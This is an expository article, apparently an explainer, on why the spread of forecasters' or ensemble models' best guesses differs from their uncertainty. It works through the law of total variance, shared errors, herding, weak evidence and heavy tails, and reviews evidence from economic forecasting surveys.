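# Disagreement Among Best Guesses Versus Uncertainty in AI Forecasts and Model Ensembles

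## How does disagreement differ from uncertainty?

When several people or computer models forecast the same quantity, disagreement is the distance between their forecasts, and uncertainty is the range of outcomes that are possible according to each person or model. Most surveys publish only one number from each respondent, so analysts have often used the distance between those numbers to measure how unsure the group is. This measure can be very inaccurate, especially for extreme outcomes such as a new technology arriving very late.

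Three forecasters might expect a technology to arrive in 2032, 2034 and 2036, respectively. Each year is a best guess, a single number offered as a forecast. Each forecaster also has a full distribution, which assigns a probability to every outcome he or she considers possible. If all three distributions are normal (the symmetrical bell curve) with a standard deviation of six years, the first forecaster gives about a two-in-three chance that the technology will arrive between 2026 and 2038.

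The median of a distribution is the point with half the probability on each side, which here is the same year as the best guess. A quantile is the point with a given share of the probability below it. The first forecaster's 90% quantile falls late in 2039, so that forecaster puts a 90% chance on arrival by then. The tails are the extreme outcomes at either end. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, 36 here, and the standard deviation is its square root.

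The first, second and third forecasters' curves give probabilities of 1.5%, 3.3% and 6.7% that the technology arrives after 2045, for an average of 3.8%. Averaging the curves in this way for every possible date gives the group's pooled distribution, though other ways of pooling give different results. Statisticians call such an average a finite mixture, and decision theorists call it a linear opinion pool. The econometrician Wallis traces the practice to Victor Zarnowitz, who in 1969 published averages of the probabilities that American economists gave for inflation and growth.

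Now suppose an analyst sees only 2032, 2034 and 2036, and fits a normal curve to them. The mean is 2034 and the standard deviation is 1.6 years, so 2045 is almost seven standard deviations out and the chance of arrival after 2045 is about one in 120 billion. The usual correction for small samples raises the standard deviation to two years, but the chance only rises to one in 50 million. The 90% quantile also falls, from about 2042 in the pooled distribution to 2036.

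This example uses a normal curve for convenience. The curve puts about a tenth of the pooled probability before 2026, while a realistic one would start at the present and extend further on the late side. That would change the 3.8%, but an analyst with only the three best guesses still couldn't calculate that figure.

### The law of total variance

The spread of the best guesses and the width of the pooled distribution are linked by an exact identity, the law of total variance. In words: the total variance is the average within-forecaster variance plus the variance of the forecasters' means. If forecaster $i$ of $n$ has a distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, then the pooled distribution of the outcome $Y$ has

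$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

Drawing a year from the pooled distribution is equivalent to picking a forecaster at random and then picking a year from that forecaster's curve. The year can land far from 2034 because of where it fell on the curve or because of which forecaster was picked. The first term measures the first source, within-forecaster uncertainty, and the second term measures the second, between-forecaster disagreement. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Prediction*, derive the identity in two steps for a Bank of England survey. The average of $Y^2$ under the pooled distribution is the average of $\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2$, and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ leaves the two terms above.

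For the three forecasters, the first term is 36. Their means are two years below, at, and two years above 2034, so the second term is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The total is 38.67, and the pooled standard deviation is its square root, 6.2 years. Disagreement accounts for 7% of the total variance. Adding the standard deviations instead of the variances would give 6 + 1.6 = 7.6 years, which is too wide.

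The second term does not depend on the first. If each forecaster had a standard deviation of one year, the spread would still be 1.6 years and the pooled standard deviation would be 1.9. If each had a standard deviation of ten years, the spread would still be 1.6, but the pooled standard deviation would be 10.1 and the chance of arrival after 2045 would be about 14%. In *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York illustrate this with two drawings taken from Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros. Both drawings show the same two best guesses, close together, but one has a narrow curve around each guess and the other a wide one. A reader who sees only a survey of best guesses cannot tell which drawing is correct.

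McNees (1994), in *Diversity, Uncertainty, and Accuracy of Inflation Forecasts*, imagines the opposite case, in which two forecasters are each very sure of themselves but very far apart. If their best guesses are 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of one year, the within-forecaster term is 1 and the disagreement term is 100, so disagreement accounts for nearly all of the pooled variance. The variance also describes this pool poorly, because the pool has two humps and almost no probability near its mean of 2040. Conversely, McNees suggests that forecasters of share prices and exchange rates may well agree on a number while all admitting that they have little faith in it.

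Forecasters' best guesses can converge even as each forecaster becomes less certain. This happens in the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), where forecasters all drift towards the same long-run average as their common information gets older. The spread of best guesses also doesn't reveal an error shared by the whole group.

The identity uses the mean of each forecaster's distribution, but a best guess need not be a mean. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, point out that surveys ask for a "best" prediction without defining the word, so one respondent may report a mean, another a median and a third a mode (the single most likely value). These coincide for a normal distribution but differ for a skewed one, so people with identical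 beliefs can seem to disagree. Suppose three people in early 2026 share a lognormal distribution with a median wait of eight years and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. The person who reports the mode will answer 2030, the median 2034 and the mean 2037. Although their beliefs are identical, their answers have a standard deviation of 2.8 years, which is wider than the spread in the first example.

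Some surveys solve this problem by asking forecasters for their distributions. In the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, about 60 respondents each quarter divide their probability among fixed intervals of inflation. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) finds that the average respondent uses nearly six of them. These responses provide both terms of the identity, but the tails are rough because the top interval has no upper limit. An analyst must assume one to calculate a variance.

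Economists do not agree on whether disagreement belongs in the group's uncertainty. Boero and colleagues prefer the first term alone, 36 in the example, because differences between best guesses do not affect it. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue for including both terms. In their view, a policy maker who relies on a combined forecast faces the uncertainty of a typical forecaster picked at random from the group. They work with past errors, for which a parallel identity holds. The average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance of the best guesses. If the technology in the example arrives in 2040, the three forecasters are off by 8, 6 and 4 years, and their average squared error is 38.67. The average forecast, 2034, is off by 6 years,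 so its squared error is 36. The remaining 2.67 is disagreement, which the usual error measure for an average forecast leaves out.

Whether disagreement adds to the user's uncertainty seems to depend on why the forecasters differ. If their differences are noise that cancels in the average, they don't add to the uncertainty of someone who uses the average forecast of 2034. But if the forecasters hold rival views of the world, one of which may be correct, the user doesn't know which one to believe, and the disagreement is part of the user's uncertainty. For these three forecasters, the choice hardly matters. The uncertainty is 6.0 years without the disagreement and 6.2 years with it, and both figures are nearly four times the spread among the best guesses.

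### Ensembles of models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task so that their outputs can be compared or combined. If each model produces a distribution, the ensemble has the same structure as a panel of forecasters. For example, *Combining Forecasts*, a paper on the British government's website, describes fitting a normal distribution to each forecast and then mixing these distributions with equal weights.

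With neural networks the standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They start several networks from different random settings and train each to output two numbers for every input, a mean and a variance. They then treat the ensemble as an equal-weight mixture. For $M$ networks with means $\mu_m$ and variances $\sigma_m^2$, and with $\mu_*$ as the average of the means, the combined variance is

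$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right)-\mu_*^2 ,$$

which is the law of total variance with its terms in another order. Three networks that output 2032, 2034 and 2036, each with a variance of 36, would give 38.67 again.

Many practitioners trained networks to output only a best guess and took the variance of those guesses as the uncertainty. This omits the first term, the average of the variances that the networks themselves predict. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared this method with networks that learn their own variance, using 20 points from a cubic curve with random noise added. The best-guess method did worse, although this was a toy problem and they judged the results from plots.

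Machine-learning researchers usually treat the average variance within ensemble members as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities (*JUCAL*, 2026). Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as which model is right or what values its parameters should have.

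That reading does not carry over to the three forecasters. Much of each one's six years presumably reflects ignorance about how hard the remaining problems are and how much money will go into them, so it is epistemic even though it sits in the first term. Even for models, the boundary between noise and ignorance can shift. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that what counts as noise in one model can become explainable variation in a richer one that tracks more of the causes.

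*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty can't be defined as the part that more data can remove, although many textbooks describe it that way. In the paper's counterexample, inputs come in two types. All the training data are of the first type, whose labels are fair coin flips. A single hidden coin toss has fixed the label for the second type. A model learns nothing about the second type from more examples of the first, but one example of the second type would reveal its label. The uncertainty about that label is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, yet more of the same data doesn't reduce it.

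### Three quantities that reports confuse

In a survey of best guesses, the standard error of the group average can also be mistaken for the spread of the guesses or the uncertainty about the outcome. The standard error measures how precisely a sample of forecasters estimates the average best guess of all such forecasters. It equals the standard deviation of the best guesses divided by the square root of their number. For the three forecasters, the standard deviation is 2 years with the small-sample correction, so the standard error is 2/√3, or about 1.2 years.

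The difference shows in a larger group, such as 300 forecasters, with a hundred choosing each of the three years as their best guess and each forecaster having the same six-year standard deviation as before.

| Quantity | Question it answers | 3 forecasters | 300 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the best guesses | How far apart are the forecasters? | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Standard error of the average | How well does the sample fix the average best guess? | 1.2 years | 0.09 years |
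| Standard deviation of the pooled distribution | How far might the arrival date be from 2034? | 6.2 years | 6.2 years |

With 300 forecasters, the standard error has shrunk to about five weeks. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns against using the standard error to measure how much individual values vary, since it becomes tiny in a large sample however widely they are spread. An article that gave the experts' forecast as "2034, plus or minus five weeks" would be correct about the average opinion but far too precise about when the technology will arrive. The chance of arrival after 2045 is still 3.8%, as it was with three forecasters.

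The figure in the last row only summarizes what the forecasters believe. Whether it deserves trust depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

Specialists make this mistake too. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same scientific findings in charts that showed how precise the estimated average was, how much individual outcomes varied, or both. People who saw only the precision of the average could greatly overestimate a treatment's effect, while those who saw both judged it more accurately. The experiments concerned research results, not forecasts, but a survey report that gives only an average and its standard error leaves out the same information as the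 charts that misled people.

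## When does the spread of best guesses understate the risk of extreme outcomes?

Forecasters who all make the same mistake, or who all know very little, can agree closely on a year and still be wrong by a decade. We can use a few small models to calculate how much the spread of their guesses understates the uncertainty, and when it overstates it instead.

### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose each forecaster's best guess $g_i$ equals the true date $T$ plus two errors:

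$$g_i = T + c + e_i .$$

The error $c$ is shared by all forecasters, and $e_i$ is specific to forecaster $i$. Suppose there are 25 forecasters, $c$ has a standard deviation of four years, each $e_i$ has a standard deviation of two years, and all the errors are independent. Because $T$ and $c$ are the same in every guess, the spread depends only on the individual errors and is about two years. An analyst who divides this spread by √25 gets a standard error of 0.4 years.

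Averaging shrinks the individual part of the error from 2 years to 0.4, but it leaves the shared error $c$ unchanged because every guess contains it. The average's typical error is therefore √(16 + 0.16), or 4.02 years, which is twice the spread and ten times the standard error. The chance that the technology arrives more than eight years after the average guess is 2.3%, but a normal curve fitted to the spread of guesses would put it at about one in 30,000.

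Adding forecasters doesn't help. With 1,000 of them, the standard error falls to 0.06 years, but the true error is still 4.0. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of forecasters has errors with the same correlation $\rho$, that number is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. Here $\rho$ is 16/20, or 0.8, so the 25 forecasters provide as much information as 1.24 independent ones, and a panel of any size with this correlation can't exceed 1.25.

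Drawing half the panel from another field would reduce the average's typical error to about 2.9 years, if the forecasters from that field shared an error of the same size as the first group's but unrelated to it. The spread would typically rise to about 3.5 years, because the two groups would disagree. An analyst who used the spread to measure uncertainty would conclude that the forecast had got worse.

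The error that forecasters share can come from an event after the forecast that nobody could have foreseen. Lahiri and colleagues model economic shocks this way and prove that, as the panel and the record of past forecasts grow, the measured error of the average approaches the standard deviation of the common shock. A flaw in data or assumptions that everyone relies on has the same effect on the average. Someone could in principle find and correct such a flaw, but not by looking at the spread.

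Election polls offer a rare chance to measure shared error, because many organisations estimate the same number and the vote then reveals it. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most published margins imply, and polls of the same election shared an error of about 2 points on average. Over the whole period these shared errors favoured neither party, so subtracting a constant would not have fixed them. When the researchers simulated unbiased polls with double the normal sampling variance, the simulated averages still fell closer to the results than the real ones did, which suggests that the polls were not simply noisier than pollsters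 admitted.

One explanation for the error that polls share is that polling firms struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Theoretical margins of error also greatly understate the largest misses. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, finds that 23% of 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025 missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, when 5% should have. The worst 5% misjudged the gap between the candidates by about 13 points or more, against a theoretical margin of about 7. These misses include each poll's own error as well as the error that polls share.

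Language models can also err together, although it is hard to say how much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares probabilities from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, older models from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which by the formula above makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But this correlation is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because each error is the stated probability minus the outcome (one for yes, zero for no), so an event that was hard to predict adds to every model's error. Two forecasters who independently picked probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would show a correlation of 0.86 on questions that split evenly between yes and no. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the probability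 of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

### Herding and selection

Forecasters herd when they move their guesses towards those of others. The effect on the forecast depends on whom they copy. If all 25 forecasters in the example move halfway to the group's average, the spread falls from two years to one, but the average and its four-year error stay the same.

Copying a single person is worse. Suppose the 25 forecasters start with no common error, so their average is typically off by 0.4 years. They then all move their forecasts halfway towards that of a well-known outsider, whose own error has a standard deviation of two years. Each forecast now includes half of the outsider's error. The spread is one year, which suggests a standard error of 0.2 years, but the average's typical error has risen to 1.02 years.

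In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, estimated geographical facts and Swiss crime figures five times in a row and were paid for getting close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average or everyone's answers for some questions and nothing for others. When they saw this information, their guesses converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, and the students became more confident. If forecasters behave like this, asking them how sure they are won't correct for the narrower spread, because each forecaster's own uncertainty has shrunk too.

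Social influence doesn't always make the average less accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first guesses had a long tail of very high answers, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. Equal influence worked better when the first guesses were closer to a normal distribution. A few extreme answers can badly distort a simple average, and a group that gives one member more influence will usually be favouring someone whose answer is less extreme.

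Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, argue that members of the Blue Chip panel, who forecast the American economy for a newsletter, increasingly herded. Between 1977 and 2011 the variance of their forecasts of economic growth fell by more than 70%, while the average forecast made 18 to 24 months ahead became less accurate. A calmer economy could explain the closer agreement but not the larger errors. Ferderer and Freedman suspect three causes: the spread of shared computer models, growing agreement on economic theory, and the declining value of a prize for accuracy that had given forecasters a reason to differ from one another. One firm shared its model openly and encouraged others to start from the Blue Chip average, and a few years later it won the prize twice in three years.

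They concede that this part of the evidence is largely anecdotal. The period they study also includes the 2008–09 recession, which may account for much of the lost accuracy. Forecasters shared the error of failing to predict that recession. They cite a count by Ahir and Loungani in which consensus forecasts at the end of the preceding year predicted none of the 62 national recessions of 2008 and 2009.

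Forecasters who read the same statistics and use the same models can make the same mistake, such as missing a recession, without copying one another, and their average will be just as wrong. *Do macroforecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows that the usual tests for copying, or herding, detect it where there is none, for example when forecasters differ only because of noise. The tests gave no support for herding when applied to American survey forecasts of inflation and growth from 1981 to 2013.

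The selection of respondents can also narrow the spread. Suppose the best guesses of everyone qualified to forecast a technology follow a normal curve around 2040 with a standard deviation of eight years. Suppose also that only those who expect it before 2040 take part in the survey, perhaps because the others saw little point in working on it. The respondents' average is then about 2033.6, with a standard deviation of 4.8 years. However many people respond, the survey understates the field's disagreement, and its average is more than six years earlier than the field's. Real selection is presumably less sharp than this cut-off. In polling, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that telephone surveys miss people without telephones and that supporters of a trailing candidate may be less willing to respond. More than 90% of the people election pollsters try to survey don't respond, so even a modest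 difference in willingness could matter.

### Forecasters with little evidence

Forecasters can also agree because none of them has learned much. Suppose they all start from the same prior, the distribution each holds before seeing any evidence of his or her own, with a mean of 2040 and a variance of 100. Each then sees one private signal, equal to the true date plus independent noise with variance $s^2$. With normal curves, the best guess is a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean. The weights are proportional to precision, which is one divided by the variance, so the weight on the signal is

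$$w=\frac{1/s^2}{1/100+1/s^2}=\frac{100}{100+s^2}.$$

Precisions add, so each forecaster's own variance after seeing their signal is $1/(1/100+1/s^2)$, which equals $100(1-w)$. The guesses differ only because the signals do, and each forecaster gives their signal weight $w$, so the variance of the guesses is $w^2s^2$, or $100\,w(1-w)$.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Weight on the signal | Variance of the best guesses | Each forecaster's own variance | Typical error of the average of 25 guesses |
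|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.92 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 1.0 years |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 25 | 50 | 5.1 years |
| 30 years | 0.10 | 9 | 90 | 9.0 years |

In a survey of best guesses, the groups in the top and bottom rows would look almost the same, with spreads of 2.8 and 3.0 years. The people in the top row agree because they have good evidence. Those in the bottom row have such poor evidence that they sensibly give it a weight of only 10%, so they all stay close to 2040. Each person in the bottom row would give a 10% chance to arrival more than 12 years after their own best guess, but a normal curve fitted to the spread of the group's best guesses gives a delay that long a chance of about one in 30,000.

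The spread is largest in the middle row, where the evidence is exactly as noisy as the prior, and it shrinks in both directions. The variance among the guesses is 9 whether forecasters give the evidence a weight of 0.1 or 0.9, but each forecaster's own variance is 90 with the first weight and 10 with the second.

*Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) builds this model for forecasts of company earnings and lets some analysts have better signals than others. The prior plays the role that $c$ played earlier. If its mean is wrong, every guess includes part of that error. The prior contributes $100(1-w)^2$ to the average's squared error, which is 81 in the bottom row, and the private noise adds only 0.36.

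They also derive a formula for the forecasters' own variance from observable numbers. With 25 forecasters, it is 24/25 of the variance of the guesses plus the expected squared error of their average. For the bottom row, that is 8.6 + 81.4 = 90. Companies report earnings every few months, so researchers can estimate the expected squared error from past errors. For the first arrival of a new technology, there are no past errors.

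### When the spread is too wide

The same model can also produce a spread that is too large. In the middle row, 25 people each hold a separate signal with a standard deviation of ten years. Someone who saw all the signals would have a precision of 1/100 + 25/100, and so a variance of 100/26, or about 3.8, which is a standard deviation of about two years. The best guesses have a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of five years.

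Averaging the guesses doesn't make full use of the forecasters' combined evidence. Each forecaster gives half the weight to the prior, so the average does too, whereas someone with all the signals would give the prior a weight of 1/26. This is why the average has a typical error of 5.1 years in the table. The five-year spread happens to be about right for someone who uses the average, but it is much too wide for someone who could combine the signals directly.

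If the average guess is 2036, for instance, the signals must average 2032, because each guess lies halfway between its signal and 2040. Someone who saw all the signals would answer 2032.3. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, proves that averages of calibrated forecasts generally fail to use all the forecasters' private information. In his example, two doctors each give a patient a 90% chance of being healthy, one from a scan and the other from a blood test. A doctor who saw both results would be more than 90% sure, but every kind of average gives 90%. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by moving the average away from the prior, which is called extremizing. The correction works only if the signals are separate. If the 25 forecasters had all read the same report, moving their average from 2036 to 2032.3 would count that report many times.

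Other causes of excess spread have little to do with evidence. Respondents may interpret a question differently. If half of them take "arrival" to mean a first demonstration and answer 2032, while the others take it to mean widespread use and answer 2040, the standard deviation is four years even if everyone would agree on both dates. Respondents may also have different loss functions, which Li and Tay (2017) list among the proposed explanations for disagreement in *The Role of Macroeconomic, Policy, and Forecaster Uncertainty in Forecast Dispersion*. For example, a forecaster who would suffer more from predicting too late a date than too early a one may report an earlier year than he or she expects.

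Careless answers can greatly increase the standard deviation. If one of 25 respondents types 2134 instead of 2034, a standard deviation of two years becomes nearly twenty. Li and Tay kept only responses whose best guess fitted the respondent's own full distribution, which also removed outliers that looked like mistakes. Such noise may be common. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) explains conflicting test results for inflation and growth forecasts with a simple model in which forecasters differ mainly because of idiosyncratic factors or reporting errors.

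Some forecasters seem to exaggerate their differences on purpose, perhaps for publicity. Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, finds signs of this in annual growth and inflation forecasts, except at the shortest horizon, where forecasters tend to herd. His later paper gives reason to treat such tests with caution. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found that housing construction forecasts also scattered away from the consensus. In Canada and the United States, stronger scattering was associated with lower accuracy. Any of these causes can occur alongside a shared error, so a spread may be close to the right size by accident.

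### Medians that hide the tails

All the models so far use normal curves, in which the standard deviation determines the tails. Realistic distributions for arrival dates are lopsided, and so are economic forecasters' beliefs. Li and Tay examined American surveys from 1992 to 2016 and found that individual forecasters' distributions tended to extend further towards high inflation and low growth.

Two forecasters in early 2026 might both give a median wait of eight years for a technology, using lognormal distributions with standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.2 on the logarithmic scale. Their best guesses are both 2034, so the spread is zero. But the first forecaster gives about a 0.05% chance of a wait longer than 30 years, while the second gives 13.5%. The second also gives a 12% chance that the technology arrives within two years, and the first gives almost none.

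Even one such forecaster can account for nearly all of the pooled distribution's tail. If nine people out of ten hold the narrower distribution and one holds the wider, the pooled chance of a wait longer than 30 years is 1.4%. About 97% of that chance comes from the one person with the wider distribution, whose best guess is the same as everyone else's.

Two forecasts can have the same median and variance but give very different chances of extreme outcomes. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is symmetrical like a normal curve but has heavier tails, so its probability falls much more slowly far from the centre. Suppose one forecaster uses this distribution and another uses a normal curve, both centred on 2034 with a standard deviation of six years. The chance of arrival after 2046 is nearly the same, at 2.0% under the heavy-tailed distribution and 2.3% under the normal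 curve. The chance of arrival after 2058 is 0.3% under the heavy-tailed distribution, about a hundred times the 0.003% under the normal curve. Someone who used the law of total variance to get the correct standard deviation, but wrongly assumed a normal curve, could therefore still understate the chance of very late arrival by that factor.

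## What have economic forecasting surveys shown?

Economists can test these models because a few surveys ask the same people for both a best guess and a full probability distribution. Official figures for inflation and growth come out every few months, so researchers can also check both answers against what happened.

The oldest such survey is the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Each quarter, a few dozen economists from universities and private firms predict inflation and growth, then divide 100% probability among ranges of possible outcomes. One of them might predict inflation of 2.3%, then give a 60% chance to inflation between 2% and 3% and 20% each to the ranges just above and below. The Bank of England has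 run a similar survey since 1996 and the European Central Bank since 1999. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) point out in *Surveys of Professionals* that the American and European surveys are unusual in collecting and publishing both the single-number predictions and the probabilities.

In 1987 Zarnowitz and Lambros published the first study to compare forecasters' best guesses with their probability distributions, using American surveys from late 1968 to 1981. They defined consensus as the degree of agreement among best guesses of the same figure, and uncertainty as the width of the distributions that the same people gave for it. The spread of the best guesses tended to be smaller than the width of the distributions, so it understated uncertainty. But the two measures were positively correlated, meaning forecasters tended to be less sure in quarters when they disagreed more. Rich and Tracy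 (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, call this association modest.

The spread of forecasts can correlate well with true uncertainty and still be too small. If it were always half the true standard deviation, the correlation would be perfect, but anyone using the spread as the standard deviation would greatly underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Most later studies report correlations, which are little help in judging whether the spread is the right size for estimating that chance.

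### Shocks that hit every forecast

In 2010 Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng offered an explanation of when the spread of forecasts should work as a proxy for uncertainty. As in the earlier model of shared errors, they split each forecaster's error into a common part $c$, caused by economic shocks after the forecast, and an individual part $e_i$. If the parts are independent, the variance of forecaster $i$'s error is $\sigma_c^2+\sigma_i^2$.

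The next step is to average this over the panel. Because only the individual parts separate the best guesses, the average of $\sigma_i^2$ in a large panel is their expected variance, which is the disagreement $D$. The average forecaster's uncertainty is then

$$U = D + \sigma_c^2 .$$

Here a typical forecaster's uncertainty already includes $D$, whereas the law of total variance adds $D$ to the uncertainty that forecasters state. The formula also assumes that forecasters know how large both kinds of error are likely to be.

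Suppose the best guesses have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and each quarter until the outcome adds an independent common shock with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The variances of the shocks add up, so the uncertainty from these shocks grows with the horizon. In the last row of the table, the economy becomes volatile, with shocks three times as large and best guesses somewhat more spread out.

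| Forecast | Spread | Common shocks | Total uncertainty | Spread as a share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead, calm | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 80% |
| One year ahead, calm | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 55% |
| Three years ahead, calm | 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 36% |
| One year ahead, volatile | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.90 | 32% |

The spread of forecasts is close to the actual level of uncertainty only when common shocks are small, as they are over short horizons in a calm economy. If the variance of the common shocks is large but steady, the spread can still show changes in uncertainty, because $U$ and $D$ then rise and fall by the same amount. In a volatile economy, the spread can misstate the level of uncertainty and also miss changes in it. Lahiri and Sheng tested this on the American survey and, according to Rich and Tracy's summary, found that disagreement and uncertainty moved together only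 in periods of low volatility.

Disagreement over long horizons may also have a different source. Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, find that in normal times American forecasters disagree about inflation far in the future because they hold different long-term beliefs. These differences could presumably last for years, whether or not inflation became harder to predict.

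### The American record

D'Amico and Orphanides (2008), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Forecasting*, studied American forecasts of inflation about a year ahead from the end of 1968 to early 2006. The correlation between disagreement and average uncertainty was about 0.4, so disagreement accounted for only about 15% of the variation in uncertainty. The average inflation forecast predicted uncertainty slightly better, with a correlation of 0.47, because forecasters tended to be less sure when they expected high inflation.

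The two measures also diverged over time. Disagreement rose somewhat with inflation in the 1970s and then declined, and by the last decade of the sample it was lower than at the start. Average uncertainty rose and fell too, but only back to about its original level. An analyst who tracked only disagreement would have concluded that economists had become more certain about inflation than they were in the late 1960s, but the economists' own probability distributions did not support that conclusion.

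The difference between disagreement and uncertainty seems to matter to investors. The term premium is the extra return investors require for tying up money in longer-term bonds. For bonds with a two-year horizon, D'Amico and Orphanides found that this premium correlated at 0.59 with average uncertainty but only 0.25 with disagreement. They caution that the two measures move together too much to separate their effects precisely.

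These correlations may be weak partly because uncertainty is hard to measure. Almost 80% of the American respondents who used only two intervals gave multiples of 10%. An answer of 40% and 60% might come from someone who is that sure, or from someone who rounded a 4% chance in the next interval down to zero. The normal curve that best fits any two-interval answer has a variance of zero, which is too small. D'Amico and Orphanides therefore treated the uncertainty of these respondents as small but unknown, and fitted a curve to the uncertainty of the whole panel.

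In 2003, Giordani and Söderlind fitted normal curves to the American survey answers and reported a strong positive relationship between disagreement and uncertainty. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2014), in *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters’ Uncertainty*, show that when a forecaster gave probabilities to only two intervals, the variance returned by the 2003 study's software depended on when it stopped searching for a better fit.

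Changes to the questionnaire cause another problem. The American survey used intervals one percentage point wide at first, two points wide from 1981 to 1991, and one point wide again from 1992. Wider intervals make the calculated variances less accurate, so researchers who study all three periods can mistake a change in the questionnaire for a change in forecasters' beliefs. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026) return to this problem in *Survey design and professional forecasters*, which suggests that economists have still not settled how to use the American survey to measure uncertainty over several decades.

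### Opposite results from the Bank of England

The Bank of England's survey has given both a negative and a positive answer. Boero, Smith and Wallis first studied the years from 1996 to 2005, when inflation stayed between 1.9% and 3.2%, and found that disagreement was not a useful proxy for uncertainty. Their second study covers 27 quarterly surveys from May 2006 to November 2012, with about twenty respondents in each. This period includes the financial crisis, and the correlations were much higher:

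| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Growth | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Boero and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful proxy for uncertainty when it fluctuates widely, but that small movements in it mean little. They see the same pattern in the United States, where Zarnowitz and Lambros found a positive relationship during the high inflation of the 1970s, and later studies that added the calmer decades found a weak one. But Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, note that a few quarters around the start of the crisis account for most of the British evidence.

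This conclusion seems to contradict Lahiri and Sheng, who expect the proxy to fail in volatile periods. Separating the size of the spread from its movements resolves part of the conflict. In a calm period, the spread may be about the right size, but neither measure moves much, and rounding or a change in who responds can hide any relationship between them. A crisis pushes both measures up, which produces a high correlation even if the spread is the wrong size.

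In the British survey, disagreement rose proportionately much more than uncertainty did. Suppose the spread triples from 0.4 to 1.2 points in a crisis, while average uncertainty rises from 1 point to 1.5. The wider spread correctly indicates that uncertainty has risen. But an analyst who had learned in calmer times to multiply the spread by 2.5 would now put uncertainty at 3 points, twice its actual level. Even a good correlation between the two doesn't provide a fixed multiplier for converting spread into uncertainty.

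### European forecasters one by one

In a 2018 paper, Rich and Tracy studied individual respondents to the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2017. Each quarter, a little over 40 people forecast growth, inflation and unemployment a year ahead. For each person, Rich and Tracy measured uncertainty as the width of the middle half of their forecast distribution, and disagreement as the average distance between that person's best guess and everyone else's. Disagreement accounted for almost none of the variation in uncertainty. The relationship was stronger, but still weak, when they compared whole distributions instead of best guesses.

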